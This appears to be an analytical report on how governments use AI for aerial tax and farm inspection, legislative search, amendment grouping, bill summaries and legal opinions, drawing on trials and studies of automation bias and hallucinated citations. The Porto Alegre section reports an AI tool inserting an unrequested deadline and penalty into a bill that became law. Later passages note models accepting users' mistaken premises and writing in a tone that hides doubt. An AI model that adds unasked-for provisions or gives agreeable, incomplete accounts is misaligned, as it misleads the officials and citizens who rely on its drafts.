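The French figures are encouraging, but they come from officials at work, with no comparison group and no errors planted among the cases. They can't show whether the same officials would have done better or worse without an outline on the screen. Controlled evidence from other kinds of images gives some reason for caution.

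In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked radiologists to assess breast X-rays that came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Although the contrary evidence was visible in the images, radiologists at every level of experience did far worse when the suggestion was wrong, and the least experienced did worst.

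A mammogram is harder to read than a satellite image of a garden, so the result shouldn't be applied directly to pool detection. The comparison is closer for farm inspection, where competent inspectors might disagree about whether a patch of mixed green is pasture or scrub.

Rarity also affects how often people miss what they are looking for. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people who searched images resembling luggage scans missed a far larger share of the targets when these seldom appeared. Airport screeners look for rare objects. Officials reviewing flags do too if the software is good, because few of the flags are then false alarms.

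In the French setting, more than half of the detections are wrong, so officials regularly reject cases and have little reason to assume that the next one is right. If the software were much more precise, they might well catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. The tax authority could test this fairly easily, since it has thousands of old detections whose outcomes it already knows.

### The case for inspecting from above

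Whatever their error rates, these systems have to be compared with what administrations did before, which was mostly to inspect very little. France Urbaine, an association of large French cities, told Pirès Beaune and Amiel that the fair comparison is with what the same money would have achieved through physical checks. The two members of parliament agreed, and they see saved time and resources as the main benefit. Tax staff in the Puy-de-Dôme were reluctant at first, but they also reported that the tool freed up time for more valuable work.

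The strongest argument for satellite inspection is its coverage. Farm agencies typically used to check claims from around one farm in twenty each year, whereas satellites pass over every farm. In the Amazon, much of the forest clearing happens where no inspector would come by chance. Existing methods had left the 20,356 pools in the French trial off the tax roll.

Revenue is a weaker argument for the French project than it first appears, because some of it can be collected only once. The project will cost about €35 million in total, and the Sénat found in 2024 that the sums claimed from owners already came to nearly twice the initial investment. But about 58% of the almost €10 million from the trial was back tax, and the lasting gain was about €4 million a year.

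Equal treatment is harder to assess. Finding undeclared pools makes the tax fairer, because owners who declared theirs already pay it. France's national audit court criticised the authority on this ground in 2023 for leaving out Corsica and the overseas *départements*, though Pirès Beaune and Amiel found that the system had reached Corsica that year. The software also applies the same threshold to every property, whatever the owner's status.

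But the same threshold doesn't produce the same errors everywhere. An owner with old trees is less likely to get a letter than one with a bare lawn. Billard, the union official, pointed out that photographs are more approximate on Réunion, with its mountains and dense housing, and that distances on a slope are hard to judge. Small farms have more parcels that the satellites can't classify, so their owners may have to send more photographs. An authority can check for these differences without new technology by comparing how often its officials reject flags in different areas.

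Fewer visits benefit most people, since a farmer who gets a green light doesn't have to spend a morning with an inspector. They also change what inspectors know. The number of cadastral surveyors in the French tax administration fell from 1,156 full-time posts in 2015 to 816 in 2025. Much of that decline came before the new system, so the software can't have caused all of it. But the unions fear that the remaining surveyors will spend their time confirming shapes on a screen and have less local knowledge to offer the municipal commissions that advise on property tax. This could also affect the quality of review, since someone who has measured a few hundred garden buildings is more likely to notice a wrong outline than someone who has only seen them from above.

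## Tracking and summarising legislation

An official who uses AI to follow legislation depends on it more for some tasks than for others. A search tool determines which texts she sees first. Software that groups amendments also treats some of them as raising the same issue, and summarising a text requires choosing what matters in it. She depends on AI most when it forecasts how legislators will react, because she has no text to check the forecast against.

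### Finding the relevant texts

When DSIT published its description of Parlex in December 2025, about 400 British civil servants had registered for the pilot. Each search returns a ranked list of results, each with a relevance score, an excerpt and a link to the original. An AI summary is optional, and a pink outline distinguishes it from the parliamentary record. DSIT advises users to treat the tool as a starting point, like a web search, and never to rely on a summary as a definitive source.

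This advice helps with texts that the search has returned. Users also need to know what the search covers so they can judge what it may have missed. DSIT lists legislation and case law among the material that Parlex can search, but the sources it then specifies are debates since 2020, written questions since 2014 and members' profiles. On that basis, an official looking for ministers' promises in a 2016 housing debate would find written questions from that year but none of the speeches, and might conclude that ministers had promised nothing if she did not know about the cut-off.

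DSIT credited Parlex with cutting research time from hours to minutes while it was still evaluating the tool, and it gives no accuracy figure.

An official most needs to know a search's recall, the share of all relevant texts that it finds. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies uses AI to analyse and classify legislative material in a programme called Ulysses. The Chamber's design for matching documents to members' requests, included in the IPU's collection, lists recall as a measure of success. The expert handling a request receives at least twelve documents, rates each one and can tell the system about relevant documents it missed.

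Suppose that nine of the twelve are relevant but the archive contains thirty relevant documents. Precision is 75%, but recall is only 30%. As with missed pools, reviewing the list won't reveal the other twenty-one. A ministry could estimate a bill tracker's recall with fairly little work by having one person go through every bill from a past month and compare the relevant ones with the alerts.

The IPU's collection describes how systems should work, so it contains measures of success rather than results. Ulysses is also changing. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Chamber is introducing an internal chatbot and making it easier for staff to use outside models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT. Users would learn little about a chatbot's answers from a recall figure for the document search.

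### Grouping amendments

On 23 September 2015, opposition senators in Italy submitted more than 82 million amendments to a constitutional reform, generated by software that made tiny changes to a basic text. The Senate's staff processed and classified them in three working days using GEM, an experimental system that groups amendments by similarity, and the Senate's presidency ruled almost all of them inadmissible. Silveira e Silva (2026) describes the case in *Fluência sem compreensão*, drawing on an Italian study, and notes that staff could not have done this work by hand. He is a legislative consultant at Brazil's Federal Senate and writes in a personal capacity.

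In the Italian Senate's design for a similarity tool, also in the IPU's collection, a member of the documentation staff selects the texts, the software groups them, and the same person reviews the groups and can change the settings and try again. The Senate would measure success by whether the groups remain stable and whether users are satisfied and understand how the software measures similarity. None of these measures shows whether the amendments in a group would have the same legal effect. Brazil's Chamber has a similar design that aims to group amendments by meaning or by their impact on the bill, but it relies on user feedback and visual inspection of charts to assess the result.

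Similar wording can have very different legal effects. Suppose that new rules on rent apply to "tenancies that begin on or after 1 January". Thirty amendments change the date, and another replaces "begin" with "continue", which would extend the rules to almost every existing tenancy. Because the texts are nearly identical, the software puts all thirty-one in one group. An official opens the first, sees a new date and writes a single note for the minister on the whole group. The note covers only the change of date, so the minister has no advice on extending the rules to existing tenancies when the committee reaches that amendment.

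The software can also separate amendments that have similar effects. An amendment that deleted the words "that begin on or after 1 January" might have much the same effect as the one with "continue", but the software could put it in another group. Silveira e Silva reports both risks from the research literature. He also cites a warning that similarity software can treat references to "art. 3" and "art. 13" as similar, although the two articles may be unrelated.

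When amendments are nearly identical, a simple safeguard is to have ordinary comparison software mark every word that differs from the first amendment in the group. The official then reads one amendment in full and thirty short differences. This would have exposed "continue" immediately. It works less well for amendments that share a subject but not their wording, so somebody has to read those separately.

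Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, a British charity that studies Parliament, told Stokel-Walker that when tools such as the UK's Consult sort texts into themes, people still have to check that the themes are accurate. The pressure to skip this check may increase as amendments become easier to write. Silveira e Silva cites a July 2026 press report that about 2,100 European Parliament staff, roughly a fifth of the total, regularly used general AI assistants to draft amendments, speeches and questions. The press report also described problems, including an abnormal rise in the number of amendments.

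### What a summary leaves out

A reader can check every sentence of a summary and still be misled by what is missing. In an invented case, a bill limits the deposits that landlords may take. A public housing agency lets 6,000 flats and holds an average deposit of €1,600, or two months' rent. A language model summarises the bill for the ministry in three sentences:

- Deposits may not exceed one month's rent (clause 4).
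- Landlords must refund any excess within 30 days (clause 5).
- Landlords who fail to do so face a fine (clause 7).

The official follows all three links and finds that each sentence is correct. When parliament passes the bill, she advises the agency to refund €800 per flat, €4.8 million in total, within 30 days. But under clause 31, clauses 4 to 7 take effect only after eighteen months. The agency has returned the money far too early and now has half as much security against damage and unpaid rent. She would have noticed a wrong refund deadline in the summary when she opened clause 5, but she had no reason to open clause 31.

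A search for "rental deposits" may have ranked clause 31 too low for the model to receive it, because the clause mentions only clause numbers and a date. The model can miss exceptions in the same way. If clause 2 defines "landlord" to exclude public bodies, the agency owes no refunds, but the definition may be dozens of pages away from the limit.

Officials can guard against the most predictable omissions from a summary by checking the same few points in every bill: when each part takes effect, whom the bill exempts, how it defines its main terms, what it repeals, and what happens to existing contracts. These points are often covered in a few short clauses, which an official can read in full even when the bill is eighty pages long. This check won't reveal an unusual provision, such as a new power for ministers in an annex, so somebody still has to read the whole text of any bill that matters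 to the ministry.

Parliaments differ in whether they plan to check summaries before readers see them. In the Italian Senate's design for summarising bills, a model writes the summary and the Senate's website shows it directly to citizens, researchers and journalists. Accuracy is one measure of success, but the design includes no staff review. In the Chamber of Deputies, researchers led by the University of Bologna are developing a tool that summarises committee amendments, partly for the secretariats of political parties. According to Interoperable Europe's *GENAI4LEX-B*, the team has prepared a short manual on interpreting the output and has so far worked with only small parts of the material, partly because of computing costs. The description includes no error rate.

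Legal scholars disagree about how strictly to regulate such summaries. Silveira e Silva reports that Rangone and Megale class them as ancillary, alongside transcription and translation, and would require only that authorities disclose their use. Gangi Chiodo argues that a system summarising amendments for members about to vote directly influences the decision and belongs in the high-risk class. The deposit example supports Gangi Chiodo's point about influence, since the summary determined the advice although nobody had asked the system for any. It is less clear that every summary should be classed as high-risk, since a reader who only wants to know whether a bill concerns housing loses little if the starting date is missing.

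### Predicting how legislators will react

DSIT does not intend Parlex to predict the outcome of bills, policies or elections, and warns that it may miss tone and the wider political context. However, the uses DSIT lists include preparing ministers for debates and "understanding parliamentary sentiment towards a bill". An official who reads that ten members of the governing party have criticised a bill can easily take this as a forecast that all ten will vote against it.

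The record of debates is weak evidence for forecasting how members will vote. Some members criticise a bill and then vote with their party, while others oppose it without ever speaking. A summary can report accurately what members said and still mislead a minister about what they will do. Links to the speeches don't help, because the mistake is in inferring votes from them. Someone who knows the members has to judge that inference.

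A ministry can test its forecasts by recording them before a vote and comparing them with the result, but the comparison can mislead. If the ministry expects a member to oppose a bill and therefore doesn't talk to her, her vote against it will seem to confirm the forecast, although a conversation might have persuaded her.

### Highlights and summaries: an experiment with law students

In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of AI help with reading legal texts. They asked 206 students from nine American law schools to read three complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and answer questions about them. Some students worked without AI. Others saw a one-sentence summary beside the text, blue highlighting in the text, or both. The highlighting was a by-product of the summary, and darker words had influenced the summary more.

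Students who had only the highlights took just under 16 minutes on average, about 30% less than those without AI, who took just over 22 minutes. The summary alone saved no time, and the summary and highlights together saved less than the highlights alone. Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in all four groups. The comparison between the most and least accurate groups rules out a difference of roughly seven percentage points or more, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest loss of accuracy.

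The experiment does not show that summaries are harmless, because it tested a summary that accompanies a text, whereas a minister often receives a summary in place of the text. The students had the complaint on the screen throughout. One question asked in which state a debt company had an address for legal documents, a detail that no one-sentence summary would contain, so they had to look in the complaint.

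Other conditions made the task easier than tracking a bill. The students had no time limit and could see the questions before they started reading, while an official often doesn't know in advance which clause will matter. Two lawyers had judged every summary in the experiment fit to publish, a standard met for only 58 of the 100 complaints in the original sample. The answers were in the complaint itself, whereas a bill's effect often depends on other laws that it amends. The data date from 2022, so the model is much older than the ones ministries use now.

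The result on highlighting is more useful for legislation, because a highlighted bill still contains the clauses the software did not mark. Highlighting could draw readers away from those clauses, but in a parallel study with the same participants, Nielsen and colleagues found that it did not change the share of time participants spent on each part of a complaint. The Italian Senate has a design for a tool that highlights passages meeting chosen criteria, and a ministry could try something similar for starting dates and exceptions, though it should test the tool on bills first. Nobody knows why the highlights saved time, since students who had them did no better on the questions whose answers were highlighted.

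### Whether fluent text lowers a reviewer's guard

Silveira e Silva mainly studies the use of AI to draft bills, but reviewers there face a similar problem. He argues that good form acts as an "anaesthetic" on review. Clumsy drafting makes readers suspicious enough to check the references. A language model writes smoothly even when it cites the wrong law, so readers lose that warning.

The argument is plausible, but Silveira e Silva does not measure the effect. He relies on research into automation bias, including the maze experiments described earlier, which varied the effort of checking but not the quality of the prose. A direct test would place the same errors in polished and clumsy drafts and compare how many the reviewers caught in each.

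Some of his own evidence counts against his argument. He cites an August 2026 Politico report in which current and former staff of the US House of Representatives' drafting office describe AI-written drafts full of unsuitable terms and wrong citations. These specialists noticed the errors, although correcting a draft could take longer than writing it from scratch. But their accounts can't include the errors they missed, so the report doesn't refute his argument.

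The staffing of the same office gives more reason for concern. Over three two-year Congresses, the number of lawyers grew by 59% while their average experience fell by 22%. Silveira e Silva takes these figures from budget testimony that the office's head, Warren Burke, gave in March 2026.

| Time in the office | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty years or more | 16% | 9% |
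| Less than ten years | 41% | 58% |

For every 100 lawyers the office had at the start, these percentages imply that 16 had at least thirty years' experience and 41 had less than ten. By the end, those numbers would be about 14 and 92. Average experience therefore fell mostly because the office hired many new people. But the experienced lawyers also train the others, and there are now more than six less experienced lawyers for each of them, up from about two and a half.

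The figures show that the office has less experience per lawyer, though Silveira e Silva acknowledges that the causes may be unrelated to AI. His claim that its reviewers now miss more errors is an inference. The office also offers a service that adjusts the form of a bill without any legal analysis, and it has handled more than 200 bills and resolutions this way. His fear that members will use this service for AI drafts that no lawyer has examined is also an inference. This could happen, but the testimony does not distinguish text written by AI from other text that reaches the office from outside.

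### What software can check

Silveira e Silva lists eight defects he considers typical of AI-drafted bills. They fall into three groups according to how well software can detect them.

| What software can do | Defects |
|---|---|
| Verify the error | The bill refers to a provision that does not exist or is no longer in force; it reproduces outdated wording; it gives a new provision a number already in use; it reuses the number of a provision that was repealed, vetoed or struck down |
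| Signal a possible error | The bill inserts a provision in the wrong place; it displaces earlier rules without listing them as repealed |
| At most find relevant laws for a lawyer to compare | The bill conflicts with a general law; it regulates separately a matter that a basic law already covers |

Verification requires an official database that records which version of each law applied on which date. Silveira e Silva claims that automation would deal with half of the defects, but he means half of the types and doesn't count how often each occurs. At one point he also works with six types instead of eight. The division is therefore helpful for allocating work, but it can't be used to estimate how much of that work software could take over. He says that his explanation of why models reproduce outdated wording is an untested hypothesis, as is his suspicion that the problem is particularly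 bad for Brazilian law.

Another advantage of software that only retrieves existing law is that it can return an empty result, whereas a general-purpose language model tends to answer whether or not it has found anything. A prototype built into LEOS, the European Commission's drafting editor, suggests existing definitions and references in a separate panel, and the drafter must accept a suggestion before it enters the bill.

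A ministry could divide the checking of summaries between software and officials in a similar way. If a bill has a clause on when it takes effect, software can check that the summary mentions the date. It can also flag any clause containing "does not apply to" that has no counterpart in the summary. An official would then judge whether leaving that clause out would mislead the minister, since only the official knows what the minister has to decide.

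Automated checks can also find human mistakes. Stokel-Walker reports that a member of the public in Estonia built an AI tool that found errors in draft legislation. The errors let online casinos avoid tax, which cost the state about €2 million a month.

### The water meters of Porto Alegre

In 2023, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, introduced a bill to exempt residents from paying to replace stolen water meters. Every committee and the full council approved the bill unanimously, and the mayor signed it on 23 November. The councillor revealed only afterwards that an AI tool had written the entire text from a one-sentence request.

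According to accounts that Silveira e Silva collected, partly from the press, the tool had added a thirty-day deadline for replacing the meter and a consequence for missing it, neither of which the councillor had asked for. The deadline is now part of the city's law, and the councillor said publicly that he did not know where it had come from.

The rule setting a thirty-day deadline passed through every stage of the procedure although its author could not explain it. Anyone who had relied on his one-sentence request as a summary of the bill would not have known that the deadline existed. Thirty days may well be a sensible deadline, and nothing in the case shows that it has done any harm. The committees had the clause in front of them and could have questioned it.

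Silveira e Silva accepts that bills written by lobbyists also contain choices that the member who signs them hasn't noticed. But he argues that a careful reviewer of an industry association's draft can ask who benefits from each clause, while a clause written by a language model may have no such interest behind it.

Silveira e Silva contrasts Porto Alegre with the state assembly of Santa Catarina, where a member introduced an AI-drafted bill on publishing stocks of medicines in February 2023. The member disclosed that AI had drafted the text when he presented it, and his office's legal staff had already reviewed and changed it. Silveira e Silva attributes the difference between the cases to this disclosure and review rather than to the technology, but he acknowledges that two partly reconstructed cases can only illustrate this.

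His main proposal is that members should declare when they have used AI to write a bill or an amendment, and that the text should have a technical review before it reaches the committees. The committees in Porto Alegre would have known from a declaration that software had written the bill, but somebody would still have had to ask why the deadline was thirty days.

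## Drafting legal opinions

When a ministry considers extending a cleaning contract without a new tender, its lawyers write an opinion on whether the law allows it. The official responsible then decides whether to extend the contract, and the opinion stays on file for auditors and judges who may later ask for her reasons.

Most opinions are only advisory. But under the 1993 statute that organises the AGU, Brazil's federal attorneys' office, an opinion binds the whole federal administration once the president has approved and published it.

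The official needs the reasons as well as the answer. If the cleaning company raises its price after the lawyers have said yes, she can tell only from the reasoning whether their approval still holds. Other lawyers also reuse the reasoning. AGU's *Revista Labori* (2026), the magazine of the office's innovation laboratory, describes one case. Brazil's innovation law makes partnerships easier for research institutions, and lawyers had long assumed that only bodies devoted mainly to research could qualify. The laboratory's lawyers argued that the statute only requires a body to include research in its mission. The AGU obtained research-institution status on that reading, and the federal audit court, the comptroller's office and the intelligence agency followed. This account comes from the people who won the argument, but the other bodies could adopt the reading only because it came with reasons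 they could apply to their own missions.

An AI system that drafted from the archive of earlier opinions would probably have found the narrow reading many times over and repeated it.

### The AGU's system and the rules for using it

The AGU has about 8,000 lawyers. Its document system, Sapiens, has more than 100,000 users and also serves state and municipal attorneys' offices. Conceição (2026), an AGU attorney, describes the AI tools built into Sapiens, known as iAGU, in *Inteligência Artificial e Transformação Digital da Advocacia Pública Brasileira*.

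The writing assistant works inside the text editor. It summarises long documents, expands short notes into arguments, corrects grammar and rewrites text in plain language. A chat function helps find precedents and prepare complex drafts. Other functions classify incoming court documents and extract facts such as a claimant's age. The assistant draws on the AGU's templates.

Most of the documented uses concern lawsuits. Microsoft's *With the adoption of AI, AGU seeks to improve efficiency*, an undated page from the supplier, describes an early test in which GPT-4 prepared the basis of an appeal from the court file and the AGU's earlier arguments in similar cases. A lawyer then reviewed and completed it. According to Conceição, another tool fills in draft settlement offers and defences in social security cases by following decision trees that specialist lawyers wrote.

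Interest in such tools stems from the number of documents lawyers have to produce. Conceição reports that the AGU produced more than 22.5 million legal documents in 2023. With 8,000 lawyers, that is about 2,800 each per year, or roughly a dozen per working day. Many of these documents must be short and repetitive, but nobody can examine a dozen original legal arguments a day.

The AGU's guide to generative AI, as Conceição summarises it, places the tools at the level of "assistance" on an international scale of automation. The lawyer must review, validate and sign every document, and cannot delegate this duty. The guide prohibits using the tools on classified files or entering sensitive personal data into them.

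*Guia de Boas Práticas do uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa*, by Bastos, Silva and colleagues, comes from a national network of public lawyers' offices and is on the website of Porto Alegre's city government. It allows public lawyers to use AI to help with research, drafts and reports, but reserves the decision and its legal justification for a human. Lawyers may use only tools that their office has approved. They must check the output for invented information and bias, and should remove personal data where possible.

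Both guides make the lawyer responsible for errors. Bastos and colleagues tell lawyers to review the output carefully, but don't say which sources to open, how to look for missing ones or how much time to allow. A lawyer who reads a draft twice and finds it convincing could believe she has complied.

### Five kinds of error

Suppose that the ministry signed its cleaning contract in 2022 and now asks whether it may extend it. An AI draft that says yes could be wrong in several ways:

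- **An invented source.** The draft cites a judgment that no court ever gave.
- **A real source that does not support the claim.** The judgment exists, but it concerns building work, or the sentence in quotation marks is not in it.
- **Law from the wrong date.** The draft applies today's procurement rules to a contract that still falls under the old ones, or the reverse.
- **A missing counterargument.** The draft omits a ruling that treated repeated extensions as a way of avoiding a tender.
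- **A premise accepted from the person asking.** The ministry wrote that the contract allows an extension, and the draft builds on that, although the option expired last year.

A clerk with access to a legal database can find an invented source, but a faulty premise that the draft accepts is harder to find because every source cited may be real, current and correctly quoted.

### How often models invent or misuse sources

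The best-known hallucination rates for legal questions are now mainly of historical interest. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that Dahl and colleagues found in 2024 that general-purpose models hallucinated on 58% (GPT-4) to 88% (Llama 2) of questions about US federal court cases. Magesh and colleagues then tested commercial research tools that retrieve legal texts before answering. Companies had marketed some of these tools as free of hallucinations, but they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, as *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports.

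Newer studies count false citations rather than false answers, so their lower figures don't measure progress since then. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations of US cases. The share of false citations fell from about 25% with the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. They counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or the name and reference belonged to different cases, so these rates exclude real cases cited for the wrong rule.

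If 6.57% of citations are false and errors occur independently, an opinion with twenty citations has a 74% chance of containing at least one false citation. At a rate of 1.23%, the chance is 22%. Liu and colleagues add that newer models cite more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check.

Models from 2026 do better on statutes. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law and checked every section they cited against the statute book. The best models almost never invented a section, even from memory, while GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9% of the sections it cited and a version with extra legal training invented 11.1%. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models invented few or no sections, but some smaller models that rarely or never used the tool still invented around a fifth of those they cited. An office should therefore find out whether a model actually searches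 before relying on it.

The test covers only whether a section exists. Liu and colleagues tried using AI to check the harder question of whether a source supports the claim. They planted errors in excerpts from real court briefs and asked AI agents, which could search legal databases, to find them. The agent using GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of the passages it flagged were wrong.

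| Planted error | Share found by the GPT-5 agent |
|---|---|
| A quotation with a word or two changed | 95.2% |
| A real case that does not support the claim | 83.2% |
| A wrong page reference | 52.8% |

About a quarter of the citations in this material were false. False citations would be rarer in most drafts, so a larger share of the agents' flags would be false alarms. Some false alarms arose because the free database the agents used lacked a genuine case, which would happen less often in a government office with a full subscription. The agents also found more than ten mistakes by human lawyers in briefs from before 2022.

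### Law from the wrong date

A language model learns the law as it stood when its training data ended, but a legal opinion often depends on an earlier or later version. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives the example of a German police officer who ordered a blood test for a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. That was unlawful at the time, but the law has allowed it since August 2017, so a model that applies today's text to the case gives the wrong answer.

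An AI system wrote 697 questions about six German statutes, and two senior law students and a lawyer accepted 312 of them. Of these, 115 concerned law that had changed after the models' training data ended, 113 required an older version of one provision, and 84 required combining several provisions, at least one in an older version.

The models answered from memory, with web search, or with statutes filtered by date. To filter the statutes, a program took the date of the events from the question and gave the model only the versions in force at that time. Another AI model marked the answers, and its marks agreed well with a legal expert's on a sample of 192.

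| Full marks for the result / for the reasoning | From memory | Web search | Statutes filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, law changed after training | 40% / 0% | 47% / 3% | 83% / 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older version of one provision | 35% / 4% | 64% / 42% | 81% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, several provisions | 26% / 0% | 64% / 32% | 79% / 37% |

Giving the model statutes filtered by date roughly doubled or tripled the share of correct results compared with relying on its memory. Some of that gain comes from having the statutes at all, rather than from filtering them by date. Prior and colleagues removed the date filter for a subset of questions and report a substantial drop in accuracy, but give no figure. Web search was less reliable, and did markedly worse on events before late 2014 than on more recent ones.

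The gap between results and reasoning matters more for legal opinions. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right result from memory in 40% of cases but never earned full marks for its reasoning. This is possible because many of the questions amount to "lawful or unlawful". Even with the right statutes, many correct results came with flawed reasons, so a lawyer who agrees with a draft's conclusion still has to check its reasoning.

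A date filter also needs the right date. For the cleaning contract, this could be the date of its signature, the ministry's request or the planned extension, depending on the transitional rules. Sometimes the version of the law hardly matters. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) tested German rules on how many operations of a given type a hospital must perform. The current text still lists the thresholds for earlier years, so a model did equally well with the current and the date-correct version. The model also seemed to have memorized the thresholds already.

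### Missing arguments and accepted premises

Omissions are hard to count because somebody must first decide what a good lawyer would have included. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, use a court's own judgment as the standard. They asked seven models to predict how the European Court of Human Rights would decide 13 cases on freedom of assembly, then compared the predicted outcomes and reasons with the Court's judgments. Both were significantly closer to the judgments when the models were given material on the Court's established method of analysis. A government lawyer could likewise give a model the steps of the legal test and require an answer to each one. But ministries often ask for an opinion before any court has ruled, so she would have no judgment to compare the answers with.

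The way an opinion is written can also hide doubt. *GPBam* (2026), a test based on German public law exams, instructs models to write authoritatively and forbids disclaimers. That suits an exam, which supplies all the facts. In a ministry, the file may be incomplete, and the most useful sentence in an opinion may be one noting that the signed contract is missing.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* says that models probably accept mistaken legal premises from people without lawyers and build on them. The argument also applies to ministries, where the department that wants the extension writes the request and selects the file. Engel and colleagues expect parties in court to word their submissions so that an AI system assesses them favourably. An official who badly wants a yes could do the same, perhaps unintentionally. A tool that expands short notes into arguments increases this risk because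 it produces arguments for whichever side the notes take.

### The trial with Pakistani judges

The largest experiment on AI in legal work in a public institution took place in Pakistan's trial courts. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) built JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that searches about 128,000 court opinions and 943 statutes. It links its answers to the passages it used.

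They randomly assigned 1,559 judges from 118 district courts, about half of the country's trial judges, to three groups:

- 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and targeted training in six evening sessions of 90 minutes. They practised research, summarising and drafting with the tool, and learned to check its sources.
- 180 judges received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 judges took the general course without getting the tool.

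Targeted training had a large effect on use. Judges who received it logged in about 56 times and entered about 212 prompts, compared with 10 logins and 25 prompts for those with the tool and the general course. They also asked for more summaries and improvements to their own text, and asked fewer open legal questions, which the course had described as especially prone to hallucination. In about a fifth of all prompts, judges still handed over part of the substance, such as working out the right decision or writing the reasons without much input of their own.

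In the main result, a district with median exposure, where about 20% of judges had received the tool and targeted training early, resolved 1,848 more cases a year than it would have if none had. That increase equals 6.3% of the average of about 29,200 cases. The judges did not report working longer hours.

Pakistan publishes case numbers by district, so Mehmood and colleagues based this figure on a comparison of districts with larger and smaller shares of judges trained in March 2024, not on a direct comparison of the three groups. They used case numbers for the end of 2024, before the other two groups took their course in 2025. The trial therefore shows that targeted training increased use of the tool, but not that it led judges to resolve more cases than access with a general course would have.

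The size of the effect is also a reason for some caution. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole 6.3% increase, and all judges handle similar numbers of cases, that fifth resolved over 30% more cases on average. That is a lot for a tool they sent about five prompts a week, although they may have passed on what they learned to colleagues.

Mehmood and colleagues found no sign that quality suffered. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, a change that isn't statistically significant under the stricter corrections. But appeals are a weak measure of legal correctness. People appeal when they notice an error, can afford to and expect to gain from it. They may not notice that a judgment cites a case for a point that isn't in it, and a fluent judgment might discourage them from appealing. The figures also cover only appeals within the trial courts. It will take years to learn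 how often the High Courts reverse these judgments.

GPT compared opinions that the same judge had written before and after the training. It chose the later one in about 59% of pairs in the targeted group and 42% in the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who judged a sample agreed with GPT 70.6% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other. So the score reflects something lawyers recognise as quality, but comparing two texts for clarity and reasoning doesn't show whether the cited cases exist or are still good law. The later opinions also contained more AI-generated text, and GPT may be biased towards that style.

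### From judges to government lawyers

The findings on training probably apply to government lawyers too, since in any legal office, using AI to improve one's own text carries different risks from asking it an open legal question. The productivity result is harder to transfer, because a ministry benefits from more opinions only if it needs them, while Pakistan's courts gain from every resolved case. Pakistan has a long backlog of cases and fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union.

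Judges also have help that government lawyers lack. In a contested case, two parties present the facts, and each has a reason to look for errors in the other's sources. The losing side can appeal. A legal opinion usually starts from one department's version of events and may remain confidential, in which case nobody with a reason to look for errors reads it. If the opinion becomes a template, other offices may copy any errors in it before a court considers them.

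### Errors that reached official texts

In July 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. Neals's opinion attributed quotations to cases that did not contain them and misstated the outcomes of other cases. Wingate's order named parties who were not in the lawsuit and misquoted a state law. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity. Both said that the rulings had gone out before their chambers' usual review. The two cases therefore show that a court could issue a ruling without that review, but not whether the review would have caught the errors.

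Deloitte had more time to check its 2025 report for Australia's employment department. The report, which cost about A$440,000, examined the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published it, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found references to works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version disclosing that it had used a GPT-4o model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the findings and recommendations had not changed. These may well be right, but readers cannot tell how much they depended on the sources.

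In all three cases, people outside the office that produced the text found the errors. Lawyers found them in the two lawsuits, and an academic who knew the field found them in the third case. Similar errors are common in documents that lawyers and litigants submit to courts. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Liu and colleagues report that several lawyers told courts they had lacked the time to check.

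### Reviewing one draft

Suppose the AI draft on the cleaning contract is eight pages long and cites twenty sources. A review that could find all five kinds of error might go as follows. The times are invented.

1. The lawyer reads the request and the file before opening the draft, and writes down a provisional answer, so that the draft is less likely to anchor her. (45 minutes)
2. She reads the contract itself, lists the facts and dates that matter, and compares them with those in the draft. This is where she would discover that the option to extend has expired. (30 minutes)
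3. She opens every source in an official database. She checks that it exists, that it was in force on the relevant date, and that the cited passage supports the sentence in the draft. (20 sources at 4 minutes each, or 80 minutes)
4. She searches for rulings that point the other way, using her own search terms rather than the draft's. (45 minutes)
5. She tests whether the conclusion follows from the facts and sources, rewrites what doesn't hold, and states any remaining doubt. (40 minutes)
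6. She records what she changed and signs. (10 minutes)

The review takes 250 minutes. That is slightly longer than the four hours German law students have to write a complete opinion at state-examination level, according to the instructions in *GPBam*, though the students don't have to establish the facts.

If the lawyer wrote the opinion herself, she would spend the same 75 minutes on the file and the facts. Suppose she then needs 105 minutes to research both sides, 110 to write and 20 for a final check, for a total of 310 minutes. She wouldn't need to check every source separately, because she would have read each one before citing it. The AI draft therefore saves her an hour, or about 19%.

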